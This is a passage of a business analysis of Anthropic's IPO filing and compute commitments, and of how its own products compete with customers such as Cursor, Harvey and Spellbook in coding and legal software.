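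Anthropic had to disclose a good deal about both sides of that calculation when it sold shares to the public. On 26 October it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies must publish before such a sale, and by 17 November it had filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The risks alone take up 93 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that they range from human extinction to Amodei's reputation.

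The warnings about customers are more ordinary. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, writes that many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by use, and it has been trying to move them to multi-year contracts with a minimum spend in return for cheaper tokens.

Anthropic's own bills are much less flexible. Its computing commitments grew as it updated the filing, and reporters did not all count the same things. Kahn counted up to $750 billion in the original filing, including leased chips. A week later, Rijo (2026) gave a figure of $895.4 billion in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026), which takes its total from the 10 November amendment,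 reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. That is $17.7 billion a quarter, slightly more than Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, an average of over $100 billion a year, while its revenue in October was running at $80 billion a year.

In the passage Kahn quotes, Anthropic tells investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." But it is not about to run out of money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and that its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of the year. Anthropic can also get out of some of its commitments fairly easily. Fried (2026), in *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO*, reports that its deal with SpaceX could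 cost up to $120.5 billion through 2029, but either company can cancel it with 90 days' notice.

### Monasterio's argument

Monasterio thinks these commitments will push Anthropic further into the markets of companies that build on its models. He argues that Anthropic has to grow very fast to pay for the computing, and that this growth will take it into nearly every kind of software. He cites Amodei's own warning that a model company can go bankrupt if it buys computing and its growth comes even a year late. Falling model costs will not protect the startups, because they also make it cheaper for Anthropic to offer the same product. Monasterio says the model companies are right to replace startups that have no moat. He expects companies to last if they have physical assets, network effects, customers' trust or data that general models lack.

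Monasterio runs Kalepa, which sells AI to the insurance industry and presents itself as a specialist with its own data. He therefore has an interest in persuading readers that such companies will survive while undifferentiated startups fail. But anyone can check his point about the computing bill against the filing.

The argument has a gap, though, because a large computing bill gives Anthropic a reason to sell more of everything, including tokens to startups. The deciding factor is how much it can earn from the same amount of computing. In the JP Nagar example, a quiet shop's emails bring Anthropic $6 a month through the founder's API account. If the shop paid Anthropic $20 for a finished product, the same emails would bring in more than three times as much, before the cost of building, selling and supporting the product. When computing is scarce, Anthropic has good reason to prefer selling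 the finished product.

Computing capacity does seem to have been scarce in the third quarter. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, which Rijo attributes to $5 billion of short-term computing. If demand slowed, Anthropic would have spare capacity for its own products, but it would still have to pay for the computers, so it would have more reason to keep the customers who help cover the bill. Monasterio's argument is therefore more convincing while Anthropic is growing fast than it would be in a slump.

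### What Anthropic would lose

Suppose the founder has 1,000 quiet shops and pays Anthropic $6,000 a month. Anthropic launches a rival at $20 a month, so the founder moves the app to an OpenAI model. Anthropic now has to win 300 of the shops just to replace the lost revenue, before it has paid for the new product. If competition has pushed the price down to $10, it needs 600, which is a real deterrent to launching a product with one small market.

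Anthropic has less to lose by competing with the founder as models get cheaper. On Haiku 5.5, the founder pays Anthropic only $300 a month to serve the same 1,000 shops, so Anthropic could make up that loss by selling a rival product at $20 a month to 15 of them. It would also have much more to gain, because the founder's margin on Haiku is nearly 99%. An app that spends most of its revenue on tokens is safer from Anthropic, but its founder makes little money.

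Anthropic also has to think about the customers it has not yet challenged. If they react as the Android developers did, they will invest less in products built on Claude, and some will move to other models before Anthropic enters their field. According to UCLA Anderson Review, a study of the Chinese retailer JD.com assumes that a platform will not enter a market if doing so would drive out the independent sellers, because it would lose their commissions and fees. The assumption is reasonable, but the study doesn't test it. JD.com had entered only 18 of nearly 2,300 product markets in the month the researchers examined, too few to support firm conclusions.

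The filing gives Anthropic another reason to leave specialised software to others. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI help build better AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A company that believes this should be reluctant to move its best researchers to software for insurers, though Anthropic has the money to hire other people for that work.

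The larger a customer's API bill, the more it protects the customer from Anthropic competing with it. Fried reports that Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is roughly $8.3 billion, or an average of $1.7 billion each, so Anthropic would think hard before giving any of them a reason to leave. The founder with 1,000 shops pays $72,000 a year, about a millionth of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic is unlikely to worry about losing that account, though it may still stay out of the founder's market because the market is too small.

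Anthropic itself depends on suppliers that compete with it. Fried reports that nearly half of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three also invest in Anthropic and sell it computing. They earn money from both marketplace fees on Claude sales and the computing Claude uses, so they have reason to keep selling it alongside their own products. This is a good example of the coexistence Amodei described, but Anthropic has far more bargaining power than a startup. By Kahn's count, it has promised at least $389.9 billion to those three companies and SpaceX's AI business.

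## Coding tools: Cursor and Claude Code

Cursor is a code editor with AI built in. Its maker, Anysphere, paid Anthropic for access to Claude, and from February 2025 it also competed with Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code. Cursor's sales grew about fortyfold between January 2025 and May 2026, but for part of that time Anysphere spent more on serving its customers than they paid. In August 2026, Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought Anysphere for $60 billion in shares. SpaceX had absorbed Musk's AI company, xAI, that February.

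### Why Anthropic went into coding

Anthropic released Claude Code on 24 February 2025, exactly a year before Kamath's episode came out. A programmer describes a change in ordinary words, and Claude reads the project's files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Amodei told Kamath that Anthropic's staff had "a special and unique insight" into how to use models for coding because they write code themselves. An engineer who is annoyed by something in the tool can fix it the same day, and if the fault lies in Claude itself, a colleague can work on it for the next model.

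In The Singju Post's transcript, Amodei says he does not think this "generalizes to every possible industry", but it could still apply to many. Anthropic also employs lawyers, accountants and designers, and it has just produced a long stock-market filing. These employees can test a legal or financial tool on their own work, much as the engineers did with Claude Code. But there are fewer of them, and they usually have to ask an engineer to make the changes they want. Their mistakes also take longer to show. Code can fail a test within seconds, but a badly drafted clause may go unnoticed until two companies have a dispute over it.

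Amodei's account of Claude Cowork, later in the conversation, suggests that coding was a way into other fields. Anthropic had noticed non-programmers struggling with Claude Code's command line to do work unrelated to coding, so it put an easier interface on the same engine and called it Cowork. Anthropic did not need a large staff of lawyers to find that opening because its customers were already using the tool this way.

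His explanation also doesn't show why Anthropic should do better than Cursor, whose engineers write code all day too. Anthropic's advantages over Cursor were that it could train Claude to work well in Claude Code and got Claude's tokens at cost. It would have both advantages in any field it entered.

### Fast growth and negative margins

Anysphere made Cursor by modifying the code of VS Code, Microsoft's free editor. According to AgentScout's *Cursor Business Model Deep Dive*, this let the company redesign the whole editor around AI, which it could not have done with an add-on. Users could choose among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Early versions mostly completed the next few lines of code, and later ones ran agents that took on whole tasks.

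Some of the table's figures come from AgentScout, a little-known site, but those for the start of 2025 and for February 2026 agree with what Forbes reported. Others come from The Information's *The Nuances of Cursor's Gross Margin* and from an estimate by Sacra. *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (Ehsan, 2026) reports from SpaceX's accounts that Cursor brought in $608 million in the 48 days between the completion of the sale and the end of September. The last row is calculated from that figure.

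| Period | Annualised revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $100 million | AgentScout |
| June 2025 | $500 million | AgentScout |
| November 2025 | $1 billion | The Information |
| February 2026 | $2 billion | AgentScout |
| Spring 2026 | $2.7 billion | The Information |
| May 2026 | $4 billion | Sacra |
| 14 August to 30 September 2026 | about $4.6 billion | Ehsan |

So Claude Code did not take Cursor's revenue away, at least not in Claude Code's first fifteen months. Cursor's growth seems to have slowed sharply after that. Sales doubled in the three months to May, then rose only about 15% in the next three or four, though the comparison is rough because the May figure is an outside estimate. But Anysphere had been forecasting $6 billion by the end of 2026, according to devtake's summary of a TechCrunch report on the company's fundraising, and by September it was still well short.

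Profit was a bigger problem than sales. Newcomer, a newsletter about startups and venture capital, reported that Cursor's gross margin was negative overall. The worst losses came from individual programmers who used their subscriptions heavily, because Cursor had to pay Anthropic for that usage. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, the margin was minus 23%, according to The Information, so Cursor spent $1.23 on serving customers for every dollar they paid. The margin may actually be worse, because The Information cites Cursor as an example of a startup that counts part of its model bill as marketing, which improves the gross margin without changing the total loss.

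Cursor's gross margin was slightly positive early on, according to people close to the company cited in Ding's essay *cursor's warchest, xai's redemption*. The losses came later, as agents used far more tokens than autocomplete had and Anthropic began selling its own tool at a flat price.

That flat price was very hard to match. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute* relays figures from Forbes. An internal Cursor analysis found that in 2025 a subscriber paying Anthropic $200 a month could use up to $2,000 of computing. A person who had seen other analyses put the limit at about $5,000 in early 2026. These are maximums, not averages. Cursor also had an interest in making its competitor's prices look unsustainable, and it did not know what Anthropic paid to run Claude.

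But Cursor has this problem whatever the exact number is. Suppose a programmer on a $200 Cursor plan uses so much Claude in a month that Cursor owes Anthropic $5,000. Cursor loses $4,800, and Anthropic, its rival, receives the $5,000. If the same programmer subscribes to Claude Code for $200 instead, Anthropic loses only its computing costs minus the $200. Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze, in which a supplier charges a rival so much for an ingredient that the rival cannot match the price of the supplier's own finished product. A competing wrapper could not have done this to Cursor, because it would have been paying Anthropic too.

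Cursor responded by selling to large companies. Its business plans made money while its consumer plans did not, according to The Decoder, and Sacra estimates that large companies came to provide about 60% of revenue. Their contracts take longer to win but are harder for competitors to take away. Ding thinks that selling early to the biggest American companies gave Cursor a lasting lead, and that its other responses, such as adding design features and automation for office workers, did little for its margins.

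### Composer, a model of its own

Cursor's other response was to buy less use of Claude by developing its own models. It released its first coding model, Composer, with version 2.0 of the editor. A team of about 20 researchers started from open-weight models, which other companies had already trained at their own expense on huge amounts of text and code. The team then trained them further on Cursor's own data and by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Cursor was well placed to do this because it could see how programmers worked with models in its editor.

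Cursor was less open about where the base model came from. Synopticon Research's *AI Market Intelligence* (2026), from another little-known site, reports that when Cursor launched Composer 2 on 19 March, its announcement mentioned a "base model" but did not name it. Within a day a programmer had found an identifier in the software's traffic that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot. Composer 2.5 followed in May. According to Amplifying, an index of AI coding tools, it also builds on Moonshot's models, and Cursor says that more than 85% of it is its own work. It is unclear what that percentage measures. Using Moonshot's models still saved Cursor from having to train a large model from scratch, which a team of 20 might not have managed.

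At its default speed, Composer 2 cost programmers half as much per token as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Synopticon Research says in a separate analysis that Cursor ran the model through a hosting company for a fraction of what it paid Anthropic, so Cursor's margin depended on the share of requests that went to Composer.

If all of the $1.23 went on Claude, and Composer does the same work for a fifth of the cost, Cursor would break even after moving roughly a quarter of the work, or a little under, to Composer. To reach a 50% margin, it would have to move about three-quarters. That would be much harder, because programmers can choose their model and many will want Claude for hard problems. Consistent with this, Sacra reports that Cursor's gross margin had risen slightly above zero by April 2026, and credits Composer and the routing of requests to cheaper models.

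### The sale to SpaceX

Training better models required far more computing power than Cursor had. In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to supply it. The deal let SpaceX either buy the company later that year for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for their work together, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX Buys AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion Amid AI Race* (2026) and Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026). At about the same time, according to devtake, investors were discussing a round that would have valued Anysphere at more than $50 billion. They had valued it at $29.3 billion six months earlier. The company therefore had an alternative to selling, but the funding round would not have given it access to SpaceX's computers.

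SpaceX used its option in June. *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* (Dina, 2026) reported a binding agreement days after SpaceX first sold shares to the public. In July the two companies released Grok 4.5, which they had trained together, and Grok 4.6 came out two days before the sale closed on 14 August. Cursor (2026) told customers that SpaceX's computing power would let it build models that were stronger and cheaper to run.

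Grok 4.6 went a long way towards that. The technology site tbreak reports that it scored 69.9% on Cursor's own test, CursorBench, against 70.5% for Anthropic's Fable 5 at its highest setting. On FrontierCode, another coding test, Grok scored 61.3% and Fable 5 scored 63.6%. OpenAI's best model at the time led Grok by more on two other tests, with 73% against 65.9% and 34.6% against 26%. Grok's API price was $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $30 for OpenAI's model. Cursor therefore had a nearly competitive model for what it cost its owner to provide, and Anthropic had been in much the same position all along.

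Ehsan reports that the purchase price under accounting rules was $42.5 billion, and that SpaceX also granted $23.4 billion in shares that employees receive only if they stay. More than a third of the combined sum was therefore meant to retain staff. Buyers of technology companies often do this, but the amount suggests that SpaceX did not think the editor and its customer list were worth $60 billion without the staff.

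### When a supplier cuts off a customer

Two weeks after the sale closed, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor. A year earlier, in June 2025, Anthropic had similarly withdrawn most of the direct access to Claude that it gave Windsurf, another code editor. It gave less than a week's notice, amid press reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told a TechCrunch conference that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf had to look quickly for Claude capacity from other suppliers. OpenAI's purchase then fell through, and Windsurf regained access in July, after the coding company Cognition bought it.

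OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, dated 28 August 2026, proposed to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and said that Cursor would get none of OpenAI's future models in the meantime. OpenAI's contract allowed it to cancel within a limited period if Cursor changed hands. The company said it could not trust SpaceX to keep to its terms, and pointed out that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI broke them by training models on the output of OpenAI's models, which is called distillation. OpenAI also sells a coding tool, Codex, so it stood to gain if programmers left Cursor. But it had supplied Cursor for nearly four years, including more than a year when the two competed, and gave notice only when Musk became the owner.

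The cutoff never happened. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived and reached a new agreement on 2 December, with stronger protections on how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their output. By then SpaceX had renamed the editor Grok Build. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) adds that the whole GPT-6 family will be available in Grok Build. Even before the agreement, programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor by paying OpenAI directly.

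In both cases the supplier acted because of who was buying its customer, not simply because the customer had succeeded. This is some comfort to Kamath's founder, who is years away from a takeover bid. But it affects founders who hope to sell, because one of the most likely buyers is a large AI company, which may compete with their model supplier. Larger customers seem to get more warning. Cursor, which had a custom contract, got eleven weeks' notice, while Windsurf got a few days.

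Anthropic treated Cursor differently from Windsurf. Ehsan lists Anthropic's models among those still offered after the name change. One likely reason is that Anthropic relies on SpaceX for some of its computing, so cutting off a SpaceX subsidiary would be a considerable risk. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* reports that SpaceX began renting computing capacity to Anthropic in May, and that a single unnamed customer, apparently Anthropic, provided 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, lists the same rentals, along with Cursor, among the causes of the following quarter's jump in AI revenue to $7.6 billion.

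### Should a founder always choose an open model?

Composer is close to what Kamath had in mind when he asked Amodei whether founders should always build on open models. Kamath had been looking at two Chinese models, GLM5 and DeepSeek, and thought their results came close to Anthropic's.

Amodei said that the Chinese models were distilled from those of the big American companies and tuned to do well on *benchmarks*, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. He said some of these models did much worse on a new, private software test, which he did not name, than on the public ones. He also said that price mattered little to buyers "within a range", just as anyone who could hire the best programmer in the world would not settle for the 10,000th best, though both are very skilled.

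Amodei was right that the open models were behind. Ding writes that they still fall short on hard coding tasks, although the gap is narrowing. In December 2026, the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, were still some months behind the best American ones. But Amodei's point about benchmarks applies mainly to a model that a company uses without further training. Cursor trained Kimi further on the kind of work its customers do. If the original model was too closely fitted to public tests, that training could partly correct the problem.

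Price has also mattered more than Amodei suggested. By early 2026, Composer 1.5 was the second most popular model on Cursor, according to The Decoder, even though users could also choose Claude or GPT. Some of that popularity came from Cursor's automatic setting, which picks the model for the user, and Cursor gains when it picks Composer. Still, many programmers evidently found a cheaper model good enough for much of their work.

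American companies outside coding have made the same choice. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on the use of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, the report found that startups and large companies were adopting the models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customise. It named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor. The chairmen consider this a security risk, so they have some reason to emphasise how widespread it is. By contrast, ICONIQ's survey of software companies found only a small rise in the use of open-weight models.

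However, few of these companies have given up the best closed models. SpaceX had a good coding model of its own and almost unlimited computing power, but it still worked to keep OpenAI's newest models in its editor. That is strong evidence for Amodei's view of quality, at least for the hardest tasks. A programmer can send a difficult redesign to Claude and a hundred small edits to Composer. Amodei's phrase "within a range" allows for this, but he never said how wide the range was, and it looks narrow for routine work.

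Kamath's question also assumed that an open model would let a founder keep the revenue. An open model does help with costs, and it removes the danger that a supplier will raise its prices or withdraw the model, because the founder can keep a copy and move it to another host. But it gives no protection from copying, because every competitor can download the same model. Composer was hard to copy because of the data and further training that Cursor added. The JP Nagar founder, with a few hundred shops, would have little data to add and no researchers to use it.

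Chinese models also carry a political risk. The House chairmen want to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and warn that removing them later would take years. This matters to an Indian founder who hopes to sell software to American government suppliers, but not to one who sells only to local shops.

### Was Cursor just a wrapper?

The early Cursor was built like a wrapper: it was a modified copy of a free editor, connected to models that anyone could buy. But Amodei described a wrapper as "a little bit of a UI" whose revenue anyone could take, and several well-funded companies tried to take Cursor's without success. Cursor grew from $100 million to $4 billion while GitHub Copilot, Google's tools, OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code competed for the same programmers.

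One of Cursor's assets was its *agent harness*, the software around a model that selects the files the model receives, gives it tools and handles the results. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, credits the harness with making the editor popular and notes that it survived the change of name. SpaceX had trained its own models and built a coding tool for the terminal, also called Grok Build, but according to Ehsan that tool now runs on agent software from Cursor, the supposed wrapper.

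Cursor therefore had a moat that protected its revenue, made up of its harness, its contracts with large companies and the data that went into Composer. The moat protected its profit much less well, because a large part of each customer's payment went straight to Anthropic, which could also undercut Cursor's price. Amodei told founders not to worry about Anthropic "in particular", which may be sound advice for a simple wrapper. But a company with a successful product whose main cost was Claude had more reason to worry about Anthropic than about any other competitor.

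Cursor's neutrality may also have been part of its moat, and SpaceX has put that neutrality at risk. Ehsan writes that many programmers liked the editor partly because it favoured no model company, and may see the Grok name as a sign that they will be tied to SpaceX's models. Michael Truell, the Cursor founder who now runs AI software at SpaceX, says the company is "continuing to double down" on a choice of models. That choice also depends on Anthropic and OpenAI, which supply two of the options and make the competing tools Claude Code and Codex.

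No one can know whether Cursor could have lasted on its own. Its margin had only just turned positive when SpaceX obtained the option, and by then Cursor had over $2 billion a year in revenue and its own research team. Very few founders will have either when a model company enters their market.

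## Legal software: Harvey, Spellbook and Claude for Legal

When Kamath said his friends at Harvey, the legal-AI company, were worried, Amodei talked about biology and finance but not law. Yet law also has the kind of specialist knowledge and professional rules that he said would protect startups in those fields. Anthropic had released its own contract-review tool a few weeks earlier. Harvey's revenue then roughly doubled between March and September 2026, so Anthropic's arrival has not ruined it. But Anthropic entered the market without having to become a law firm, which is a problem for Amodei's argument.

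### What Harvey and Spellbook add to a model

A general model can list the risky clauses in a 50-page contract, but it has no record of which ones a particular client always refuses, or what the client agreed with the same supplier last year. The lawyer also wants the answer as tracked changes in the original document, with the formatting intact. Harvey and Spellbook charge for supplying the client information and making the edits in the document.

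Harvey sells mainly to large law firms and companies' legal departments. A former lawyer and a Google AI researcher founded it, according to Fortune (2025), and lawyers use it for research, contract analysis and drafting. SiliconANGLE's *Harvey raises $550M more to develop AI tools for legal teams* (2026) reports that customers can store up to 100,000 documents on its platform, which lets the model work from their own files. Bloomberg Law's *Legal AI Startup Harvey Raises Funds at $11 Billion Valuation* (2026) describes teams of Harvey "legal engineers" who work inside customers' offices, so the company sells a service as well as software.

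Spellbook, a Canadian company, concentrates on contracts and works inside Microsoft Word. The fullest description of its product is *Spellbook runs 530,000 contract reviews a month with Claude*, a marketing case study from its supplier, Anthropic, so the claims about time saved need some caution. A legal team writes a *playbook* setting out what it negotiates and what it concedes, and Spellbook applies those rules to every incoming contract. It can also find wording the team has used before and carry a changed term through all the documents in a deal.

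Much of the engineering is dull. Word's formatting specification runs to more than 5,000 pages, and Spellbook's chief executive, Scott Stevenson, says lawyers will not use a product that spoils their formatting. The company restricts its agents to editing specified paragraphs so that one customer's text does not leak. It tests a model by running the same review of the same contract ten times and scoring how consistently the model finds the problems. In 2026 it changed the model it uses for reviews after customers complained that they had to run a review three or four times to catch everything.

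Spellbook has no model of its own. It tried fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) early on and gave up. Stevenson says most of the value it adds is "in the harness that goes around the models". By the definition Amodei gave Kamath, that harness is much more than a little interface around Claude, but another good software team could build one, given time.

Spellbook's record of its users' decisions would be harder to copy. The company measures how many of its suggestions lawyers accept, which shows what they want better than a general legal test can. A new competitor would have to win customers before it could collect similar data.

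### Anthropic's plugins and the fall in share prices

Anthropic's legal plugin for Claude Cowork, released in late January 2026, reviewed contracts, sorted nondisclosure agreements by how much attention they needed, and helped with compliance. Monasterio notes that all 11 plugins were open source, so anyone could read and reuse them. The legal plugin therefore had no moat either, but it did not need one, because its users pay Anthropic for Claude.

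Investors reacted within days. Shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases and software, fell by as much as 18%, and shares in LegalZoom, which sells legal documents and services to small businesses, fell by nearly 20%. These were two of the heaviest falls in the $285 billion sell-off.

A share is worth what investors expect the company to earn over many years, so a small change in the outlook can move the price a lot before any customer leaves. In the simplest textbook formula, a company's value is next year's profit divided by the difference between the return investors demand and the growth rate they expect. If a company will earn $100 million next year and investors want an 8% return, it is worth $2.5 billion if they expect profits to grow by 4% a year forever, but $2 billion if they expect 3%. The one-point drop in expected growth lowers the price by 20%, about as much as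 LegalZoom lost.

The investors may have been right. Many business subscriptions run for a year or longer, so if a customer decided in February to leave, the lost revenue might not show up in the accounts until much later. A plugin for reviewing contracts does not replace Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's database of court decisions. LegalZoom looks more exposed, since many of its customers want a simple document at a low price.

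Anthropic went further in May with Claude for Legal. The newsletter Ultrathink describes it as a marketplace with dozens of agents for legal tasks, from reviewing NDAs to drafting policies. Hassid (2026) explains in the user guide *Claude for Legal* that the plugins come with the ordinary $20 and $100 Claude subscriptions. The contract plugin rates an NDA green, yellow or red and writes out the changes to ask for. Users can teach it their own rules, and its setup has an option for non-lawyers.

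That last option widens the market. Hassid cites a figure from Rocket Lawyer, an online legal service, that one in four small-business owners sign contracts without changing anything. Many of them were never going to buy Harvey or pay a lawyer to read an NDA. When they use Claude to read one, Anthropic's subscription becomes useful for another task without taking a customer from Harvey or Spellbook.

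### What happened to the specialists

Spellbook went from giving lawyers about 200 demonstrations a week in December to 450 a week after Anthropic announced Claude's legal tools, according to Sacra's *AI Headlines Lifted Spellbook Demos*. The article's explanation is that publicity for Claude persuades lawyers to try AI, and some then want a tool made for contracts. Spellbook encourages this with a page called *Get Claude for Law*, which offers Claude and GPT-5 through its product and warns firms about lawyers using personal AI accounts.

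Demonstrations don't always lead to sales, and the figures come from Stevenson, who has a strong incentive to present a competitor's launch as good news. Still, a company that was losing its market to Claude would not expect enquiries to more than double. But lawyers who only want to ask questions can ask Claude, and Sacra's *Foundation Models Expand Legal Funnel* says that chat-based legal products face the most direct pressure.

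Harvey has published more numbers. The table combines those from Fortune and Bloomberg Law with figures from SiliconANGLE's *Harvey raises $300M in funding for its legal AI assistant* (2025) and Stanciuc's *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation* (2026). The March revenue figure is an estimate based on Stanciuc's statement that revenue roughly doubled in the following six months.

| Date | Valuation | Annual recurring revenue | Customers |
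|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | $3 billion | over $50 million | 235 at the end of 2024 |
| June 2025 | $5 billion | not given | over 330 |
| December 2025 | $8 billion | not given | not given |
| March 2026 | $11 billion | about $200 million | 1,300 |
| September 2026 | $15.6 billion | over $400 million | over 3,000 |

Harvey's revenue quadrupled in the 13 months to March 2026, doubling about every six and a half months. It then doubled again in about six months, a period that includes the launch of Claude for Legal. These figures are too rough to show whether Anthropic's entry slowed Harvey down.

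On these figures, the average Harvey customer's annual payment fell from a little over $210,000 in early 2025 to about $133,000 in September 2026. The most likely reason is that Harvey began with the biggest firms and has since sold to smaller ones. Cheaper competition could also lower the average, and the averages alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Harvey's revenue has grown faster than its valuation, although Colliander (2026) writes in *AI-bolaget som tar över advokatjobben värderas till 140 miljarder*, an article on the Swedish business site Realtid, that valuations in legal AI are rising faster than revenue. Harvey's investors paid about 60 times revenue in February 2025, about 55 times in March 2026 and 39 times in September. That is still a very high price, and it depends on years of growth in a market that Anthropic has entered. Harvey's announcement gives no gross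 margin, so the company could be growing fast at a loss, as Cursor did.

### Did Spellbook leave Anthropic?

In an unconfirmed account from November 2026, attributed to Forbes, Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered contract review. If true, this would be a good example of a customer punishing a supplier for competing with it, but it fits poorly with Anthropic's case study, in which Spellbook runs mostly Claude models. The case study mentions Fable 5, which came out in June, so Spellbook was still relying on Claude at least four months after the legal plugin appeared. Spellbook's engineers were also using Claude Code to write their own software.

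Spellbook could change model suppliers. Spellbook's *For Technology* says the company has agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic under which neither keeps its customers' data. Spellbook already compares models on each task, and roughly 15 agent configurations handle different parts of a review, so it could switch suppliers for one part at a time.

Even if it did move the spending, the reason might have been price rather than resentment. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic has taken a hard line on discounts once customers have used up the tokens they bought, giving OpenAI an opening to be more flexible. A company with Spellbook's volume might change suppliers for a better price, regardless of the plugin.

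Losing Spellbook would not hurt Anthropic much either. Spellbook's agents review about 530,000 contracts a month. If each review used $1 of Claude, which is only a guess, Spellbook would pay Anthropic about $6.4 million a year, less than an hour of Anthropic's revenue. The loss would matter mainly as a warning to other customers.

### Harvey's own model

Unlike Spellbook, Harvey is training models. Stanciuc reports that Harvey's first model, Tenet, is a fine-tuned version of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, the Chinese company whose models Cursor also used. Harvey sends each task to the cheapest model that can do it well. It is spending part of its new money on more models and engineers to build them.

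Even if Tenet is no better than Claude at legal work, it can lower Harvey's costs, as Composer lowered Cursor's, and make Harvey less dependent on OpenAI. Sacra writes that the leading general models now match or beat specialised legal models on standard tests, so a legal startup can't expect to win on the quality of its model alone.

OpenAI has also had a financial stake in Harvey, through the OpenAI Startup Fund, which SiliconANGLE listed among Harvey's investors in June 2025. A stake in a customer gives a supplier some reason not to ruin it, but not a very strong one if the supplier thinks it can take the whole market. OpenAI wants to take over law firms' everyday work, according to the headline of another Realtid story linked in Colliander's article.

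Harvey (2026) describes its future mostly in terms of its clients, saying the money will help law firms and legal departments "build and own their intelligence at scale". This seems to mean that a firm would own its documents, methods and specially trained models, and Harvey would supply the tools and people to build them. Harvey does not discuss competition from model companies in the announcement. If the plan works, though, each firm will have put years of work into Harvey's system, and starting again with Claude will be expensive.

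A law firm could also ask who owns this intelligence. If its workflows run only on Harvey's platform, the firm now depends on Harvey instead of a model company. Some clients may also object to a Chinese base model, even though Harvey can run it without sending documents to China.

### Does knowing the law keep Anthropic out?

Most of Anthropic's staff are neither lawyers nor biologists, but Anthropic entered law anyway. It could do so cheaply because Claude had already learned a great deal of law in training and the plugin's users supply their own rules. For example, a company can tell Claude which terms it will accept in an NDA, so Anthropic's staff don't need to know them.

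Contracts suit this approach especially well. In *Scott Stevenson, CEO of Spellbook, on building Cursor for contracts*, Asplund explains that companies want contracts to be as standard as possible, whereas litigation calls for creative arguments about each case. Spellbook has benefited, and Sacra's *Building the Contract Operating System* attributes about 60% of its revenue to companies' own legal departments. But standard work is also the easiest kind for a general model to do, so Spellbook's best market is one of the parts of the law most exposed to competition from general models.

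Starting with law also makes commercial sense. In *Harvey's strategic evolution*, published by the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins argue that law sits at the centre of business and connects its other functions. Companies need contracts to sell, hire staff and buy supplies. They see Harvey as an attempt to build a platform for professional work in general. The same reasoning would make law attractive to Anthropic, which wants companies to use Claude in every department.

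Professional rules have been a weaker barrier than one might expect, because they apply mainly to the lawyer. A lawyer who uses Claude or Harvey is still responsible for the advice and must keep the client's secrets. Anthropic does not need a licence to practise law to sell lawyers a model. Tools for people without a lawyer are riskier, since American states restrict who may give legal advice, but legal professionals make up a large part of the market.

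The security that a specialist offers depends partly on the model company. Spellbook's promise that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will keep a customer's contracts rests on a promise those companies made to Spellbook, and they could make the same one directly to a law firm. The advantage of working in Word may not last either. According to The Singju Post's transcript, Amodei told Kamath that Anthropic was starting to connect Claude to Microsoft Office and would do whatever was "easiest and fastest". He also said that Anthropic might eventually want to design such tools differently.

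Spellbook is already trying to move beyond document review. *Spellbook aims to write and renew the world's contracts with AI* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports that Stevenson considers its new contract tool "bigger" than the launch of its first product. Anthropic's case study describes a recent addition that follows an agreement from a salesperson's first request through negotiation to storage and monitoring. Once a company's sales, purchasing and legal staff all use such a system, replacing it means changing how several departments work. The system would also give Spellbook a record of what was agreed and why, which a new user of Claude would have to assemble.

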